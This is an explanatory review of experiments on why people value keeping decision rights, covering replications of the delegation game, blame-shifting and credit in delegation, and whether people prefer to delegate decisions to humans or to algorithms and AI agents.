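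Five of the games are copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled. When the stakes doubled, the value of control roughly doubled too. If principals had kept control for the fun of taking part, there would be no obvious reason for its value to rise, so a larger stake seems to make control worth more. This is compatible with Owens and colleagues' finding that people gave up control when keeping it became expensive, because the bets in that study were always worth $20.

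Principals valued control for itself less when the conflict of interest was high. People have most reason to keep a decision from an agent who wants something different, but that reason is instrumental, so the method excludes it. In game 4, for example, the principal's own project pays her the same as in game 1, but the agent's project pays her only 160. A principal who cared only about money would therefore demand an effort of 60, compared with 40 in game 1, so only a demand above 60 is evidence that she values control for itself.

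The effort scale may also have contributed to this result, because a principal cannot demand effort above 100. In game 4, an agent who is certain to succeed earns the principal 160 points, which is 24 more than she expects from the control gamble, compared with 54 more in game 1. A principal with a strong taste for control therefore cannot express as much of it when the conflict is high.

### The same result in Cologne

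Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University of Cologne with the original instructions and software. Their 60 individual principals valued the decision right at 17.0 per cent on average, almost exactly the original figure. The average was positive and statistically significant in every game.

The table gives these averages for each game and its doubled version. It also shows the effort that a risk-neutral principal with no taste for control would demand, and the highest value she could reveal by demanding 100.

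| Game (doubled version) | Principal's project pays her | Agent's project pays her | Payoff-maximising demand | Highest value she could reveal | Average value, ordinary stakes | Average value, doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6) | 220 | 190 | 40 | 40% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 2 (7) | 280 | 235 | 60 | 30% | 8.7% | 20.3% |
| 3 (8) | 180 | 140 | 40 | 21% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| 4 (9) | 220 | 160 | 60 | 18% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
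| 5 (10) | 260 | 260 | 40 | 59% | 14.2% | 24.3% |

The payoffs are those at ordinary stakes. When stakes were doubled, the average value of control rose even as a percentage, from 14.1 to 19.9 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Control was worth less in game 4 than in game 1, and less in game 9 than in game 6, as expected from the original conflict result.

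The two experiments clearly differ only in Game 9, where the original principals valued control at 6.2 per cent and those in Cologne valued it at 14.5 per cent. With ten comparisons, one difference of this size could easily arise by chance, but it suggests that conflict may reduce the value of control by less than the original data implied.

In their published version (2023), Buffat and colleagues describe the match for individuals as remarkably accurate. FORRT's replication atlas, an online register of attempts to repeat published studies, lists this replication as successful and records no failures, but the register is incomplete. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023) also discusses an experiment by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in which the average across French and Japanese participants was close to the original figure.

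### Could something else produce the gap?

A successful replication can repeat a flaw in the original design. Bartling and colleagues considered several other explanations for the price gap and concluded that they couldn't account for it. The differences between the ten games provide some further checks.

Whoever held the decision right also rolled the dice, so a principal might have kept that right because she thought she would roll better than the agent, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of control. But when Bartling and colleagues asked participants what they would pay to roll the dice themselves, 91 per cent would pay nothing. Meemann reports that in a different setting, Sloof and von Siemens (2017) found that the illusion explained a substantial share of what people would pay to make an uninformed choice between two tasks, though people without the illusion still preferred to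 choose for themselves.

As in Fehr and colleagues' card game, principals started out with the decision right, so handing it over may have felt like a loss. Both research teams measured loss aversion separately, and neither found that it predicted the value people placed on control, so loss aversion over money is an unlikely explanation. These results are less informative about attachment to the right itself, because someone who doesn't much mind losing a few francs may still hate to give up a decision that is hers.

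Another explanation is preference reversal, a well-known inconsistency in which people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot, yet put a higher price on the long shot. In game 5, this could look like a taste for control. The control gamble offers an 80 per cent chance of 196 points, while the delegation gamble that matches it in expected points offers a 40 per cent chance of 260. Someone might prefer the control gamble in the delegation game and so demand a higher effort, then price the delegation gamble higher because of its larger prize.

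In games 3 and 4, however, the matching gambles have the same odds, and the control gamble has the larger prize. If people priced the gambles by the size of the prize, control should then look less valuable. The Cologne principals still valued it at 14.5 and 13.4 per cent in these games, and at 20.6 and 14.5 per cent in the doubled versions.

Reciprocity could also matter, because a principal might refuse to delegate to punish an agent she expects to be selfish, and the pricing task has no agent to punish. But in game 5, both projects pay each player 260 points if they succeed, so the agent can't choose a selfish project. Principals in Cologne still valued control at 14.2 per cent in that game and 24.3 per cent in the doubled version, though they might have wanted to punish agents for low effort.

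The experiment was complicated, and some people may have been confused even though they had to pass a test before starting. If they had named demands at random, the average would have been about 50. That would look like a taste for control in game 1, where a risk-neutral principal should demand 40, and a distaste for it in games 2 and 4, where she should demand 60. The Cologne averages were positive in both kinds of game, so random answers alone would not explain them.

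Confusion in the pricing task could be more serious. Suppose a participant can't work out what a gamble is worth and names the midpoint of its two payoffs. In game 1, with an effort of 60, she would price the control gamble at 124 points and the delegation gamble at 145. Whatever effort she had demanded, she would then appear to value control at 17 per cent, almost exactly the average in both experiments.

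But at the payoff-maximising efforts, this habit would produce values of about 54 per cent in game 2 and minus 3 per cent in game 3, whereas the Cologne averages were 8.7 and 14.5 per cent. Some people may have priced the gambles this way, but the pattern across games doesn't suggest that most did.

A principal who demands an effort of 100, or only 1, may have wanted to go further than the scale allowed, so her answer may not be the point at which she is indifferent. This would understate the value of control at the top of the scale and her wish to delegate at the bottom. Bartling and colleagues concluded that these choices didn't explain their result.

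### Two people deciding together

Buffat and colleagues also tested whether teams would value control less than individuals do. Earlier research had found that groups often come closer than individuals to caring only about outcomes. In Cologne, 30 pairs acted as principals, while their agents still decided alone. Partners could chat by computer for as long as they liked, but had to agree on every demand, effort and price.

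On average, the teams valued the decision right at 17.6 per cent, about the same as individuals did, but teams differed widely. After the experiment, the members were each asked whether they had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both partners answered no to both questions. Buffat and colleagues called these "smooth" teams and the other nine "conflict" teams.

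Smooth teams valued control at 8.6 per cent, about half the figure for individuals. In four of the ten games, the average value they placed on it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Conflict teams valued it at 38.7 per cent.

Records of the discussions support the distinction. In smooth teams, the partners' first proposals for the agent's minimum effort matched 89 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in conflict teams. Members of smooth teams confirmed a proposal before chatting with their partners in about a tenth of cases, compared with a third for members of conflict teams.

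These results don't establish that good discussion makes people value control less. Two people who both want to earn as many points as possible will tend to agree easily, so the teams that discussed things well may have contained people who would have placed little value on control anyway. Buffat and colleagues didn't assign teams to discuss things well or badly, and in 2023 they described this part of the analysis as exploratory.

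The figure for conflict teams looks especially fragile. It comes from only nine teams, and some of their averages are too high to plausibly measure a taste for control. In game 3, they valued the right at 50.3 per cent, although a risk-neutral principal who chose the best effort could reveal no more than 21 per cent. Even a team that demanded certain success from the agent, worth 140 points, would have to price the control gamble at only about 93 points to reach 50.3 per cent. With the best effort, this gamble pays either 164 or 84 points and is worth 116 on average. Extreme caution could explain such a low price, but poor choices of effort or inconsistent pricing seem more likely in teams that weren't communicating well.

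### Paying to choose between equals

Holger Herz, who co-wrote the original study, later helped develop a simpler test. In the delegation game, keeping the right to decide can earn a principal money, so researchers must remove this instrumental value. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp instead gave people a choice that had no instrumental value.

Participants made ten choices between pairs of gambles. One gamble stayed the same, while the researchers varied the top prize of the other to find the point at which each participant liked both equally. They then measured how much participants would pay to choose between two equally attractive gambles themselves instead of having someone else choose. Since participants liked both gambles equally, they had no reason to pay unless they cared who chose.

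The 1,422 online participants were willing to pay an average of 5.0 per cent of the gambles' expected value. But a participant may not value the two gambles exactly equally, in which case choosing between them still has some instrumental benefit. Freundt and colleagues therefore estimated how consistent each person's choices were. Among the 49 per cent who were highly consistent, the average was 5.6 per cent, while the remaining instrumental benefit was worth less than 1 per cent, so imprecise measurement can't explain why people paid.

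Freundt and colleagues also argue that pricing tasks like the one in the 2014 experiment give reliable results only if people answer consistently. But their lower figure doesn't show that the 2014 figure was wrong, because the two experiments measured different things. Principals in the 2014 experiment could choose a project and an effort, and their choices affected what another person earned. Freundt and colleagues' participants could only choose which of two gambles they would get. Their figure is probably most comparable to the 7.1 per cent from the 2014 experiment, since both use expected payoffs.

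Meemann took a similar approach in a laboratory experiment, asking participants how much they would pay for the right to choose between two gambles they liked equally. On average they valued the right, and they valued it more when the stakes or the risk were greater. The result also helps with the problem of attachment, because participants had to buy the right to decide, and anyone who hated giving up what she already had should have been more inclined to keep her money.

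The preference also appears outside European laboratories. Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* reports that it was widespread in large general-population samples from nine countries, though its strength differed starkly between them.

The value people place on control also differs between individuals. In the 2026 experiment, 53.8 per cent of participants would pay to choose for themselves, giving up 14 per cent of the gambles' expected value on average. Another 19.1 per cent wouldn't pay either way. The remaining 27.1 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, giving up 9 per cent on average.

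## What are people paying for, and when would they rather not decide?

To understand why some people pay to choose for themselves while others pay to have someone else choose, we need to know what they are paying for. Researchers have suggested several motives, and the owner of the piano could have any of them:

- She may want power over the dealer. If he works on commission, her price affects what he earns, and she may enjoy that.
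- She may want independence, meaning that nobody else's choices affect what she earns. Some researchers call the same motive a dislike of interference.
- She may want to rely on herself. If so, she would mind leaving the price to a coin toss as well as leaving it to the dealer.
- She may want to be the author of the result. Even if she and the dealer would both ask £1,500, she would like to be the one who set the price. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, call this a preference for authorship.
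- She may simply enjoy the freedom of having several options to choose from.

Researchers can separate some of these motives by changing who or what makes the decision. Suppose the owner would pay £50 to set the price herself, whether the dealer works on commission or for a flat fee. Her price doesn't affect a flat fee, so she isn't paying for power over his income. Now suppose a coin toss between two prices replaces the dealer, and she would pay only £20 to avoid it. No person is interfering, so £30 of the £50 was for independence and the other £20 was for self-reliance, authorship or freedom. This subtraction works only if the amounts she would pay for each motive sum to the total, and if she expects the dealer, the coin and herself to do equally well.

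### Power, interference and self-reliance

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran experimental treatments in France and Japan to measure how much of the value of control comes from independence, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on control. To the researchers' surprise, self-reliance was the only statistically significant motive in either country.

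Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, found instead that most participants in their laboratory experiment valued decision rights because they didn't want others to interfere, not because they enjoyed choosing or having power over someone else. They built a model in which people care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is, then used the experiment to measure preferences for freedom, power and non-interference separately.

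The two teams agree that power isn't the usual motive, but they disagree about whether people mind others' involvement or want to rely on themselves. This may be partly because they tested different motives. Neri and Rommeswinkel didn't test self-reliance, so a participant who refused to let someone else decide because she wanted to rely on herself would look much like one who disliked interference. It is harder to explain why Ferreira and colleagues found no significant effect of independence in France or Japan. Independence may have mattered too little, or to too few people, for them to detect.

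*Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023), the working-paper version of the study of equally attractive gambles, offers a more direct test by comparing giving up a choice to another participant with giving it up to a coin toss. On average, people would pay 67 points, or 5 per cent of the gambles' value, to keep the choice. This was not a payment for power over the other participant, whose earnings were fixed whatever he chose.

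When the alternative was a coin flip, 195 new participants were willing to pay an average of 33 points to keep the choice. By the subtraction used for the piano, about half of the 67 points was for keeping another person out of the decision. The other half was for something people also lose when a coin decides, such as self-reliance, so these figures partly support both teams.

The people whose choices were most consistent give more support to Neri and Rommeswinkel. They would pay 76 points to stop another person from choosing but only 15 to stop a coin from deciding, and the 15 wasn't significantly different from zero. That estimate is rough because it comes from 97 people. Some people also like to leave a choice between nearly equal options to chance, which would lower the average payment to avoid the coin even if the others cared about self-reliance.

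The same liking for chance may explain why some people would pay not to choose. In the coin experiment, 31 per cent of people would pay to let the coin decide. Freundt and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which 29 per cent of participants paid for a coin flip between two gambles. They also found that people who wavered a little between the gambles were more likely to pay another person to choose than those who never wavered (34 per cent compared with 22 per cent). None of these people had to worry about harming anyone or taking the blame. They may just have found it unpleasant to choose between two things they liked equally.

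Participants also knew the odds of the coin but not how the other participant would choose, and some people may dislike not knowing. Standard models of ambiguity aversion don't predict this dislike when both gambles are equally attractive, but Freundt and colleagues accept that it may have contributed.

Survey evidence favours self-reliance as an explanation for why people value making their own decisions. Across nine countries, Freundt and Herz found that people who placed a higher value on self-reliance and personal identity had stronger preferences for choosing for themselves. Differences between countries seemed to be related to power distance (the degree to which people accept unequal power) but not to individualism, though nine countries are too few to support a firm conclusion about this.

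Questionnaires can also be a poor guide to what people would pay to choose. The 2023 working paper reports no relation between that amount and people's scores on established psychological scales of autonomy and personal control. These scales mostly measure how much control people feel they have, and someone can feel in control of her life without wanting to pay for more. Most personal characteristics, such as age and income, also predicted little, although men were willing to pay about 33 points more than women.

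Power does matter to some people. In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game to isolate this motive and found that a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower earnings in return for power over what others earned. This is compatible with the results from France and Japan, because a motive that is strong in a minority can be hard to see in an average. The desire for power over others also gives people no reason to pay for a choice that affects only themselves.

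### Choices that affect other people

*The value of decision-making power in social decisions* (Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch, 2020) tested whether people would pay to avoid making a decision that could hurt others. The decision was between two ways of dividing 200 points among a principal, an agent and two receivers. The fair split gave each person 50 points. The unfair split gave the principal and the agent 90 each and the receivers 10 each.

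The principal could choose the split or let the agent choose. She made this decision nine times, each time with a different bonus or fee of up to 20 points for delegating. The receivers could do nothing about the result.

Of the 70 principals analysed, 51 per cent would give up a bonus of at least one point to keep the decision, and 7 per cent turned down even the 20-point bonus. No principal with a consistent pattern of answers paid to delegate. This surprised the researchers, because Bartling and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that some people might prefer not to choose between fair and unfair outcomes.

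Eye-tracking showed that the principals who always kept the decision seldom looked at the delegate button, and often didn't look at it at all. This suggests that they weren't weighing the bonus against keeping the decision. The others took longest to decide when the bonus was close to the amount at which they switched, as one would expect if they were making that comparison.

Much of this willingness to pay needn't reflect intrinsic value, because principals who kept the decision could choose the split they wanted. Suppose a principal wants the extra 40 points from the unfair split and thinks there is a one in four chance that the agent will choose the fair one. She would lose 10 points on average by delegating, so she should turn down any bonus for delegating that is smaller than that, even if she places no value on deciding. A principal who wants the receivers to get their 50 points has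 a similar reason to keep the decision.

Principals who always chose the same split did keep the decision more often than those who switched. The curve that Hausfeld and colleagues fitted implies that someone who always chose the fair split would keep about 6.1 of the nine decisions, someone who always chose the unfair split about 6.5, and someone who chose each half the time about 5.2. A principal who keeps five decisions will keep the right to decide when it costs her nothing but sell it for a single point. So people with little preference between the splits placed almost no value on choosing one.

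If instrumental value were the whole explanation, principals should also have been more willing to delegate when they expected the agent to choose as they would. Hausfeld and colleagues found no significant sign of this. But their experiment had only 70 principals and didn't pay them for stating accurate beliefs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also tested a choice with no instrumental value. Whoever held the decision right picked three numbers on a six-sided die. If one of them came up, the unfair split took effect, and otherwise the fair one did. Only 27 per cent of principals would give up at least a point to pick the numbers themselves, about half the share who would pay to choose in Freundt and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the two gambles in that experiment had different odds and prizes, while any three numbers on a die have the same chance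 of coming up.

Principals who kept the choice of numbers also tended to keep the choice of split (correlation 0.50), so some people probably like deciding in general. They don't seem to do it out of a wish to control others, because principals who reported a stronger wish of that kind in a questionnaire were no more likely to keep either decision.

### Letting someone else take the blame

Principals in Hausfeld and colleagues' study faced no consequences for an unfair choice. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher had already studied what happens when the people who lose out can retaliate. A principal, an agent and two receivers shared 20 points, either fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the principal and the agent and 1 for each receiver. The principal chose the split or left the choice to the agent, who then had to make it.

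The computer then selected one of the receivers at random, who could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Both receivers stated in advance what they would do in each situation. The table shows the average punishment for an unfair split, including in two variants of the experiment. In one, the principal could only choose the fair split or delegate. In the other, she could delegate to a die but not to the agent.

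| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from principal | Points taken from agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Agent | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Agent, when the principal couldn't choose it herself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A principal who delegated could escape more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. She escaped most of it even when delegating was the only way to get that split. Leaving the choice to a die protected her less, but she still lost less than the 4.64 points that receivers in the same variant took from principals who chose the unfair split themselves.

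Principals also earned more by delegating. A principal who chose the unfair split herself kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, and one who chose the fair split kept 4.80. When principals delegated, 40% of agents chose the unfair split, which left the principal with 7.69 points after punishment, and the rest chose the fair split, which left her with 4.76. Delegating therefore earned her 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76 = 5.93 points on average.

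When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of principals delegated, compared with 17 per cent when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, the delegation rate rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five. Receivers didn't become harsher towards principals who delegated, even after repeatedly seeing delegation followed by an unfair split.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the chance of the unfair split. Suppose receivers initially put this chance at 30 per cent, and it rises to 40 per cent when the principal delegates and to 100 per cent when the agent chooses the unfair split. The principal is responsible for 10 of the 70 percentage points and the agent for the other 60, so the principal gets one seventh of the blame. This measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation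 in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on the inequality of the result and 29 per cent for one based on the unkindness of each player's action.

Companies sell this kind of protection. Bartling and Fischbacher give the example of firms that supply temporary chief executives to businesses in financial trouble. One advertised that an interim executive could push through unpopular decisions and then leave, so the permanent leaders could start without facing resentment. Interim executives also bring expertise, so it is hard to tell how much of their fee pays for taking the blame.

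A principal who cares only about her earnings has a reason to delegate when punishment could reduce them, so the jump from 17 to 56 per cent doesn't show that people dislike deciding. Better evidence comes from the treatment without punishment. Six of the 35 principals delegated there, even though a selfish principal could have guaranteed herself 9 points by choosing the unfair split and a generous one could have guaranteed the receivers 5 each by choosing the fair one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these principals may have wanted the larger payoff without having to think of themselves as greedy.

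*Self-interest Through Delegation*, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, studies this motive directly in three laboratory experiments. Principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could have kept the money without hiring an agent, and Hamman and colleagues argue that they may delegate to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. Bartling and Fischbacher add that the agent may feel he is only carrying out orders, in which case nobody feels fully responsible for how little the recipient gets.

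So people may want to be responsible for some results but not others. Someone who would pay to choose her own gamble may also prefer to have another person make the decision that leaves a stranger with nothing.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hausfeld and colleagues, whose principals wouldn't pay even a point to avoid choosing between a fair and an unfair split. One difference is the price, since a slight dislike of being responsible may be enough to make someone delegate for free but not to make her pay. Another is that Hausfeld and colleagues' principals had to accept whichever agent they got, and he might choose the fair split. A principal who hires agents repeatedly can go back to one who shares little, so she gives up less control over the result.

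### Credit and goodwill

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others but grant favours themselves. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, tested the second half of this advice by repeating Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment online with American students. Their receivers could reward the principal and the agent with up to seven extra points in total, at no cost to themselves.

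Principals who chose the fair split received an average reward of 3.24 points. When they delegated and the agent chose it, they received 2.13 and the agent received 3.16. People therefore give most of the credit for a good decision to the person who makes it, just as they do with blame for a bad one. This gives people a reason to keep decisions that others will welcome, and it may be part of why they like being responsible for a result. It can't explain why people pay to choose their own gambles, since nobody else is there to reward them.

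The prospect of credit didn't make principals noticeably keener to decide. In the treatment with rewards, 16 per cent delegated, compared with 10 per cent without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But so few delegated without rewards that the rate could hardly have fallen much.

Receivers also gave principals fewer points for choosing an unfair split (0.53) than for delegating to an agent who chose it (1.67). But principals still earned more by choosing the unfair split themselves (9.53 points on average) than by delegating (about 8.31), because being sure of the larger payoff outweighed losing about a point of reward. In the earlier experiment, principals lost about three more points to punishment if they chose the unfair split themselves, which was enough to make delegation more profitable.

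A principal who keeps a decision can also lose the agent's cooperation. In *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights* (Sloof and von Siemens, 2015), managers and workers chose one of three projects: one best for the manager, one best for the worker, and one bad for both. Only the worker could look for information about which was which. In some treatments, the worker also decided how much effort to put into the chosen project, from 0 to 10. Low effort hurt the manager more than the worker.

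When the bad project was very costly for workers, the possibility of such sabotage raised the share of managers who delegated from 39 to 72 per cent. When it was less costly, the share rose only from 64 to 70 per cent. In that case, workers could already easily retaliate by refusing to look for information, and they looked only about 31 per cent of the time if the manager kept authority.

The workers seem to have objected to selfish choices more than to losing the decision. When managers who knew all the projects chose their own favourite, workers' effort averaged between 5.0 and 6.3, depending on the treatment. When workers chose that same project themselves, because it was the only one they could identify and they didn't want to risk the bad one, their effort was about 9. Sloof and von Siemens conclude that workers sabotage a project only if the manager has abused her authority. This fits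 Fehr and colleagues' finding that agents in the card game didn't reduce their effort out of resentment when principals kept the right to decide.

It is also a reason not to assume that everyone hates interference. These workers had never held the decision right, and they may have accepted that managers decide. The principals in most of the other experiments started with the right, or with an even chance of getting it, and may have felt differently about someone else taking over.

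### When the value of control changes sign

A landlord who would never let an agent choose the flat she lives in may be glad to let him tell an elderly tenant that the rent is going up, even if she values control just as much as before. The choice of flat mainly affects her and she cares about the result, so she has both instrumental and intrinsic reasons to make it herself. With the rent, she will get the increase whoever delivers the news, and the agent will take most of the blame if he does it.

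Control is worth little to people who don't mind which result they get, as with the principals who switched between the fair and unfair splits, or who have nothing meaningful to choose, as with the numbers on a die. People who dislike choosing between nearly equal options may even pay to avoid it. As the delegation game showed, the intrinsic value of control may also be lower when the principal and the agent want different things.

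Bartling and Fischbacher's figures give a sense of how much blame it takes to outweigh a taste for control. Without punishment, a selfish principal earned 9 points by deciding and could expect about 8.3 by delegating, because five of the six agents who got the chance chose the unfair split. The decision right was therefore worth about 0.7 points to her. With punishment, she could earn at most 4.80 points by deciding and 5.93 by delegating, so the right was worth about minus 1.1 points.

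Now suppose that she also values control for itself, at the 17 per cent that principals averaged in the delegation game. That would raise the value of keeping the decision from 4.80 points to about 5.6, and she should still delegate. But she should keep the decision if she puts the chance that the agent will choose the unfair split below about 29 per cent, where delegating is also worth 5.6 points. When Bartling and Fischbacher asked a separate group to guess this chance, the average answer was 34 per cent. That is close to the break-even point, so it isn't surprising that principals were divided.

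This calculation uses a percentage from a different task and leaves out principals who kept the decision because they wanted to be fair. A better test would offer principals a range of bonuses and fees for delegating, as Hausfeld and colleagues did, but would also let receivers punish the principals. Hausfeld and colleagues say they wouldn't be surprised if some people then paid to give the decision away.

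## Does the reluctance carry over when the agent is a machine?

Suppose the owner of the piano can leave the price to a computer program instead of a dealer. The program knows as much about the buyer as the dealer does and underprices by the same amount. She would treat the two alike if she cared only about the outcome, but she may not if she values control, because some motives for keeping a decision arise only when it would otherwise go to another person.

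Enjoying power over others is the motive that most clearly disappears when the agent is a program, because a program has no income to control. But this motive seems to drive only a minority of people, so removing it shouldn't change the average premium on keeping decisions much. A program also can't resent being overruled, so a manager who delegates to keep her workers cooperative has no such reason to delegate to software.

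Independence is harder to predict because it depends on how the owner sees the program. If she sees it as a tool, it interferes with her no more than a coin toss would. If she thinks about the company that wrote it, someone else is still deciding what she earns. In the coin experiment, people would pay about half as much to avoid leaving a choice to a coin as to avoid leaving it to another person, and the most consistent choosers would pay only about a fifth as much. If people treat a program like a coin, their reluctance to delegate to it should be a similar fraction of their reluctance to delegate to a person.

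The desire for self-reliance and authorship, and the enjoyment of having several options, should be just as strong when the agent is a machine. If the owner wants to depend on her own judgment, a program is no better than a dealer, and a price of £1,500 isn't hers if a program set it. She might feel differently about a program she had set up herself, for instance by typing in a minimum price, because the result would then be partly her work.

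People who delegate to avoid blame may prefer a human agent. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating to a die protected principals from punishment much less than delegating to another person did. A program may offer no more protection than the die, unless people blame its maker. But a program would suit the minority whom Freundt and colleagues found averse to choosing just as well as a person would.

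When a decision mainly affects the principal, the motives suggest that people will place a smaller premium on keeping it from a machine than from a person, but still some premium. This prediction comes from experiments with people, coins and dice. To test it with machines, researchers have to separate the value people place on deciding from their opinions of algorithms.

### Disliking algorithms and liking to decide

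Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's output even though the algorithm does better than the human alternative. That alternative may be another person or oneself, and a refusal shows very different things in the two cases.

Two piano owners could refuse to let a program set the price of their pianos for different reasons. Ann would give up £50 to set the price herself, whether the alternative was a dealer or an equally good program. Beth would happily let the dealer set it but would give up £50 to avoid leaving it to the program. Ann likes to decide and has nothing against algorithms, while Beth doesn't mind giving up the decision as long as a person makes it. A researcher who offered them only the program would see each give up £50 to refuse it, and might call both of them averse to algorithms.

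Ann's reluctance calls for a different remedy than Beth's. Beth may believe that programs make mistakes a dealer would catch, in which case a program's good record could change her mind, or she may just dislike programs. Ann could accept that the program is excellent and still refuse to use it.

Distrust of algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when Paul Meehl discussed how well statistical rules predicted outcomes and how little clinicians trusted them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made "algorithm aversion" a familiar term in 2015. Their participants could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Participants showed no aversion before seeing the algorithm perform, but after seeing it make mistakes they tended to abandon it, even when it had done better than the person. That person was another participant in some experiments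 and the participant herself in others, so the combined results don't separate a preference for people over algorithms from a wish to keep the decision oneself.

In 2018, the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference. People seem to have wanted some part in the result. A low opinion of the algorithm doesn't explain this as well, since a small adjustment can't fix a bad forecast.

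In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that across several tasks, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this pattern algorithm appreciation. But the effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Overconfidence or a preference for relying on oneself could explain this. A dislike of algorithms is a poor explanation, because the same people preferred algorithms to human advisers.

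Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more averse to algorithms in tasks they saw as subjective, such as recommending jokes, than in tasks they saw as objective, such as buying stocks. Setting a price involves both an objective task, estimating what a buyer will pay, and a subjective one, knowing how much one wants to sell.

### Choosing between a person and a program

Researchers can isolate Beth's motive by stopping people from deciding for themselves. In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, participants had to invest either with a human fund manager or with an algorithm. The manager was whoever in the session had scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. The manager and the algorithm each chose repeatedly between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was either good, with a 70 per cent chance of paying €5, or bad, with a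 30 per cent chance, and its payments gradually revealed which.

When the fees were equal, 56 per cent of investors began with the algorithm, which was not significantly different from half. When one option cost €1 more, few investors still chose it (13 per cent for the human manager and 15 per cent for the algorithm). On average, participants were willing to pay 9 cents more for the algorithm than for the manager.

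After each of ten rounds, investors saw how the human manager and the algorithm had done and chose between them again. They reacted to a good or bad record in much the same way for both, and didn't abandon the algorithm more readily after a mistake. The experiment also found no initial preference for the manager, so it doesn't support the idea that a program starts at a large disadvantage to a person. However, its 114 participants were mostly young, and other experiments on financial decisions have found a mixture of aversion to algorithms, appreciation of them and indifference.

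Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, made the same kind of comparison with people who were being judged. Workers competing for a job chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide which of them to hire. The worker doesn't make the decision in either case, so a preference for the manager would have to come from her views of managers and algorithms.

Algorithms fare much worse in surveys. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker.

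The survey results may differ from those of the investment experiment because the stakes were different. An investor who chooses badly loses a few euros, but when the risk is grave, people may want someone they can appeal to or hold responsible. The difference may also arise because survey respondents only had to state a preference, which cost them nothing, while investors had to make a choice and pay the manager's fee. The survey answers don't measure how much people value control, because Kaiser and colleagues asked which of two others should decide.

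### When people can keep the decision

To find out how many people are like Ann, researchers need to let people choose between keeping a decision and delegating it, with a human agent in one case and a machine in the other. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) comes closest to this design. It reports two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting, that measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent.

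Participants underused both the AI agent and the human agent, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

This design is strong because it compares how willing the same person is to delegate to an AI and to a human. If participants had kept decisions from the AI because they disliked AI, they should have been more willing to delegate to the human. The result also fits the prediction that reluctance weakens, without disappearing, when no other person is involved. But it doesn't prove that participants minded a machine's involvement less. They may have delegated more to the AI because they thought it would do the job better or more predictably. Telling people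 that an agent outperforms them reduces the role of overconfidence only if they believe this applies to the decision they are making.

Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, had already found in three studies that people preferred delegating to AI over delegating to humans, especially when the decision could lead to losses. They connect this to research on social risk, which comes from depending on another person. A dealer may be lazy or put his commission first, whereas people may assume that a program simply does its task. If so, they delegate more to the machine for an instrumental reason, because they expect it to be less biased.

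One of their results fits this explanation. Making the agent's process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI. Knowing how a person will decide can relieve worry about his motives, but similar knowledge about a machine would do less for people who never worried about its motives. Companies may design real products to serve their own interests, so a principal who is comfortable with software because she assumes it has no bias could be mistaken.

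The shape experiments by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues allow a rougher comparison between human and machine agents. Participants delegated about as rarely to an algorithm as to supposed human advisers, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate preference for either. Those who turned down a good algorithm gave up expected money to choose for themselves, so they paid a control premium when the agent was a machine.

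Nobody appears to have measured the intrinsic value of a decision right with an AI agent. To do so, researchers would have to remove the instrumental value of keeping the decision, as Bartling and colleagues did in the delegation game. Experiments with machines have mostly recorded how often people delegate, or how much they must be paid to do it. Both measures can show that people give up money to keep a decision, but not why they do.

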